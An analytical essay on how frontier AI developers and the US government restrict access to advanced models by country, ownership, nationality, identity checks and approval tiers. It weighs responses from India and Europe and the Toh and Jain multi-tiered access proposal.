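Google sells its AI plans in more than 150 countries and territories. A list Google published earlier in the year included India, Nigeria and Ukraine but not China, Russia or Ethiopia. The restriction depends on where the customer is, so an Ultra subscriber who travels to a country where Google does not offer that plan cannot use it there.

Some features are available in fewer countries than the model they run on. In September OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and keep working between conversations. At launch, Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK could use Astra but not dots.

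Anthropic also looks at who owns a customer. In September 2025 it barred companies that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places where it does not sell, such as China. A software company in Singapore with a majority owner in Shenzhen cannot become a customer, even though Anthropic sells in Singapore. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese developer to collect Claude's answers through a foreign subsidiary and use them for distillation. But it applies equally to subsidiaries that do not build rival models, and a minority investor with real influence would not trigger it.

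The US order against Fable 5 in June used a third test, nationality, which can't be determined from a customer's location or ownership. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic later updated its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably so it could comply with such an order. If Anthropic had held this data in June, it might have been able to keep serving Americans, though its foreign customers would still have lost access.

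Companies may also have to keep their data in their own country. In November OpenAI began to offer processing in India, Japan and Australia for GPT-6 Luna, according to its *Release notes* (2026). A hospital in Mumbai that must process its records in India can use a stronger model only if that model comes with the same option, and otherwise has to use a lighter one.

### Identity, stored data and approval

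Ordinary subscribers mainly have to give payment details. Security researchers who want a model to help with riskier work have to provide much more. For example, Anthropic requires a passport and a description of their work even for the lowest tier of its cyber programme.

Users of the restricted models also give up some privacy. Anthropic normally keeps everything customers send to Mythos, and the model's answers, for 30 days to check for misuse. This creates a risk for security work because the requests may describe unrepaired flaws, which someone who stole the records could exploit. Anthropic is preparing an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would run automated monitoring on records stored in the customer's own systems. Until it is ready, eligible cyber customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would retain nothing can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI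 offers a similar arrangement to some API customers, who must apply for it.

Approval matters more as models improve. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable model for hacking, with tighter safeguards on high-risk security requests. A security researcher without approval could therefore find Astra less helpful in their field than the older model, even though Astra is better at nearly everything else.

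A university researcher may need their employer's permission too. Digital Matters reports that GPT-6.2 is off by default for universities and large companies until the account owner enables it. Anthropic also leaves Fable 5.2 off for Enterprise customers at first. After seven days it turns the model on for staff who already have another Fable model, unless an administrator objects. These defaults give organisations time to check costs and data rules, but a researcher at a slow-moving university could wait much longer than a private subscriber.

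Some programmes give academics access, but they favour those in the US. OpenAI's Rosalind Academic Plan gives approved life sciences laboratories up to 30 ChatGPT seats free for up to a year, and their members can apply to use GPT-Rosalind, a restricted model for biology. When applications opened in October, only laboratories at US universities could apply.

### How India, Europe and companies abroad responded

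In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Indian technology policy newsletter Technopolitik, Reddy argues that the US government's control of early access has made the question of national self-reliance more urgent. Because the government helps choose the "trusted partners" who receive models first, Reddy expects a place on the list to become a competitive asset. An Indian security firm that wasn't on the list would have to compete against American firms that had already used the model for weeks.

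A country can be self-reliant in AI without building a rival to GPT-6.2 Astra. Ravindran and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras don't want India to copy American and Chinese programmes at great expense, or merely to adapt foreign products. They want Indian organisations to choose the smallest model that is sufficient, share public computing and data services instead of duplicating them, and design for Indian languages from the start. Their checklist for adopting AI includes checking which country's law governs the data.

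This is a proposal by academics, not government policy. It would suit a service that answers farmers' questions in Tamil, because a small model that runs in India would keep working whatever the US government decided. It would do much less for an Indian bank that needs to find flaws in its software before a criminal with a frontier model does. Ravindran and colleagues say access to compute is the country's main constraint, so the bank could not expect a domestic equivalent of Mythos soon.

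In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four AI "gigafactories" to give the EU more computing power of its own. Each would have around 100,000 advanced chips, about as many as OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-6 Astra. The plan predates the American restrictions, but they strengthen the argument for it. It has two weaknesses as a route to independence. Meta's experience suggests that chips alone do not produce a leading model, and the best chips come from American companies, whose exports the US government controls. ENISA's reported access to Mythos gave the EU a strong model sooner, but on terms that an American company and the American government can change.

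Companies have a more immediate problem, which is that they can suddenly lose a model they depend on. Legion, which sued over the June order, based part of its complaint on its Canadian teams' loss of access. HSF Kramer advises companies that depend on AI to review their contracts and prepare for such a loss. It also suggests that negotiating with the government may work better than suing, since Anthropic negotiated and had its models back within three weeks. But Washington has little reason to negotiate with a small foreign customer.

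The obvious precaution is a second supplier, but if both suppliers are American, a single policy change could affect both. An open-weight model run on the company's own computers or by a local host is a safer reserve. The company would have to test its software with that model beforehand, though, since prompts and tools that work well with one model often work badly with another.

### Effects on research, competition and security

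Most researchers cannot check some claims about models because access is restricted. For example, a university team with an ordinary account could not reproduce Anthropic's CyScenarioBench scores for Mythos 5.2 or for the widely sold Opus 5.5, which reached 67.6 percent with its safeguards off. The UK's AI Security Institute and companies such as Irregular do test models without safeguards, but the developers choose these outside testers. A researcher whose findings embarrassed a developer might worry that it would reject their next application for access.

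It is harder to tell how much research this has prevented, because researchers don't publish papers about experiments they could not run. The number of rejected applications would be a useful measure. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish how many applications they receive, from which countries, and how many they approve.

Willison's account of Fable 5 suggests that competition between developers widened access, since Anthropic kept its best model in subscriptions after OpenAI offered a strong alternative. Competition has this effect only on models that companies want to sell widely. Early access to a restricted model can give a customer an advantage over its competitors, but it is unclear whether the security firms among Glasswing's launch partners won customers because of it, since they were already large companies with many other advantages.

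The best evidence of a security benefit is the number of flaws that partners such as Mozilla repaired. But this shows the value of giving defenders access, not the value of keeping others out. Measuring the value of keeping others out would require knowing how many attacks the restriction prevented and how many organisations suffered a breach that they could have avoided with the model. Comparing similar hospitals with and without access would be a start. The record of 2026 is weak evidence of the restriction's value, because the period was short and attackers could also use open-weight models, which improved throughout the year.

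### The case for tiers and the case against their gatekeepers

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that the more capable, autonomous and potentially harmful a system is, the fewer people should be able to use it without conditions. They want developers to host the most dangerous systems themselves so that they keep control over them, and to leave weaker ones open to all.

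They propose three tiers. Anyone could use the first, for learning, without giving a name. The second, for research and business, would require registration, with stricter checks as capability rises. The third would cover systems at or near the frontier, which only vetted organisations could use, with a record of every use. An assessor would give each system four ratings, for capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record. The system would go in the highest tier that any of these ratings indicates. A moderately capable model could therefore be placed in the third tier if it worked for long periods with the power to act on its own.

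This is much stricter than current practice. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are at the frontier, so on a plain reading the third tier would include both, and individual subscribers would lose access to them. That seems hard to justify for the great majority of uses. A novelist who wants a manuscript critiqued needs no vetting, and Anthropic and OpenAI already separate that request from a hacker's by blocking particular abilities instead of the whole model. Their safeguards can fail, as the dispute over Fable showed, but their approach excludes far fewer people.

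The main objection to tiers is that the companies selling the models also decide who can use them, with the US government involved in some decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI currently write the conditions, judge the applications and can withdraw access. A newspaper investigating one of these companies, or a foreign rival of an American firm, might reasonably doubt that its application would be judged fairly. The advantage also accumulates, because an organisation with the best model can do better work, which makes it look like a more suitable partner for the next one.

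Toh and Jain share part of this concern. They want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign models to tiers using published criteria and evidence. For international rules they suggest a standards body like the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical rules computers use to communicate. Independent assignment would remove the developers' conflict of interest, but not the problem of nationality. Engineers adopt internet standards because otherwise their equipment would not work with anyone else's. A government has no comparable reason to follow an international standard on access when it believes its security is at stake, and the United States could still overrule the standards body with an export order.

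Some improvements would not need a new institution. Anthropic already publishes the requirements for each tier of its cyber programme, and OpenAI and the US government could do the same for theirs. Rejected applicants also need an explanation and a way to appeal to someone outside the company. Appeals would have to be quick, since a hospital under cyberattack cannot wait three months for a ruling.

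Researchers need separate treatment. Toh and Jain would require access for auditors and red teams in both upper tiers, and a developer could reserve places for academics in any country where it sells. A developer worried about misuse could have them work under supervision on its own computers. To protect their independence, it would have to promise not to withdraw access because of what they publish. A university that won approval might still be unable to afford the research. Repeating the $36 job 1,000 times to get reliable statistics would cost $36,000.
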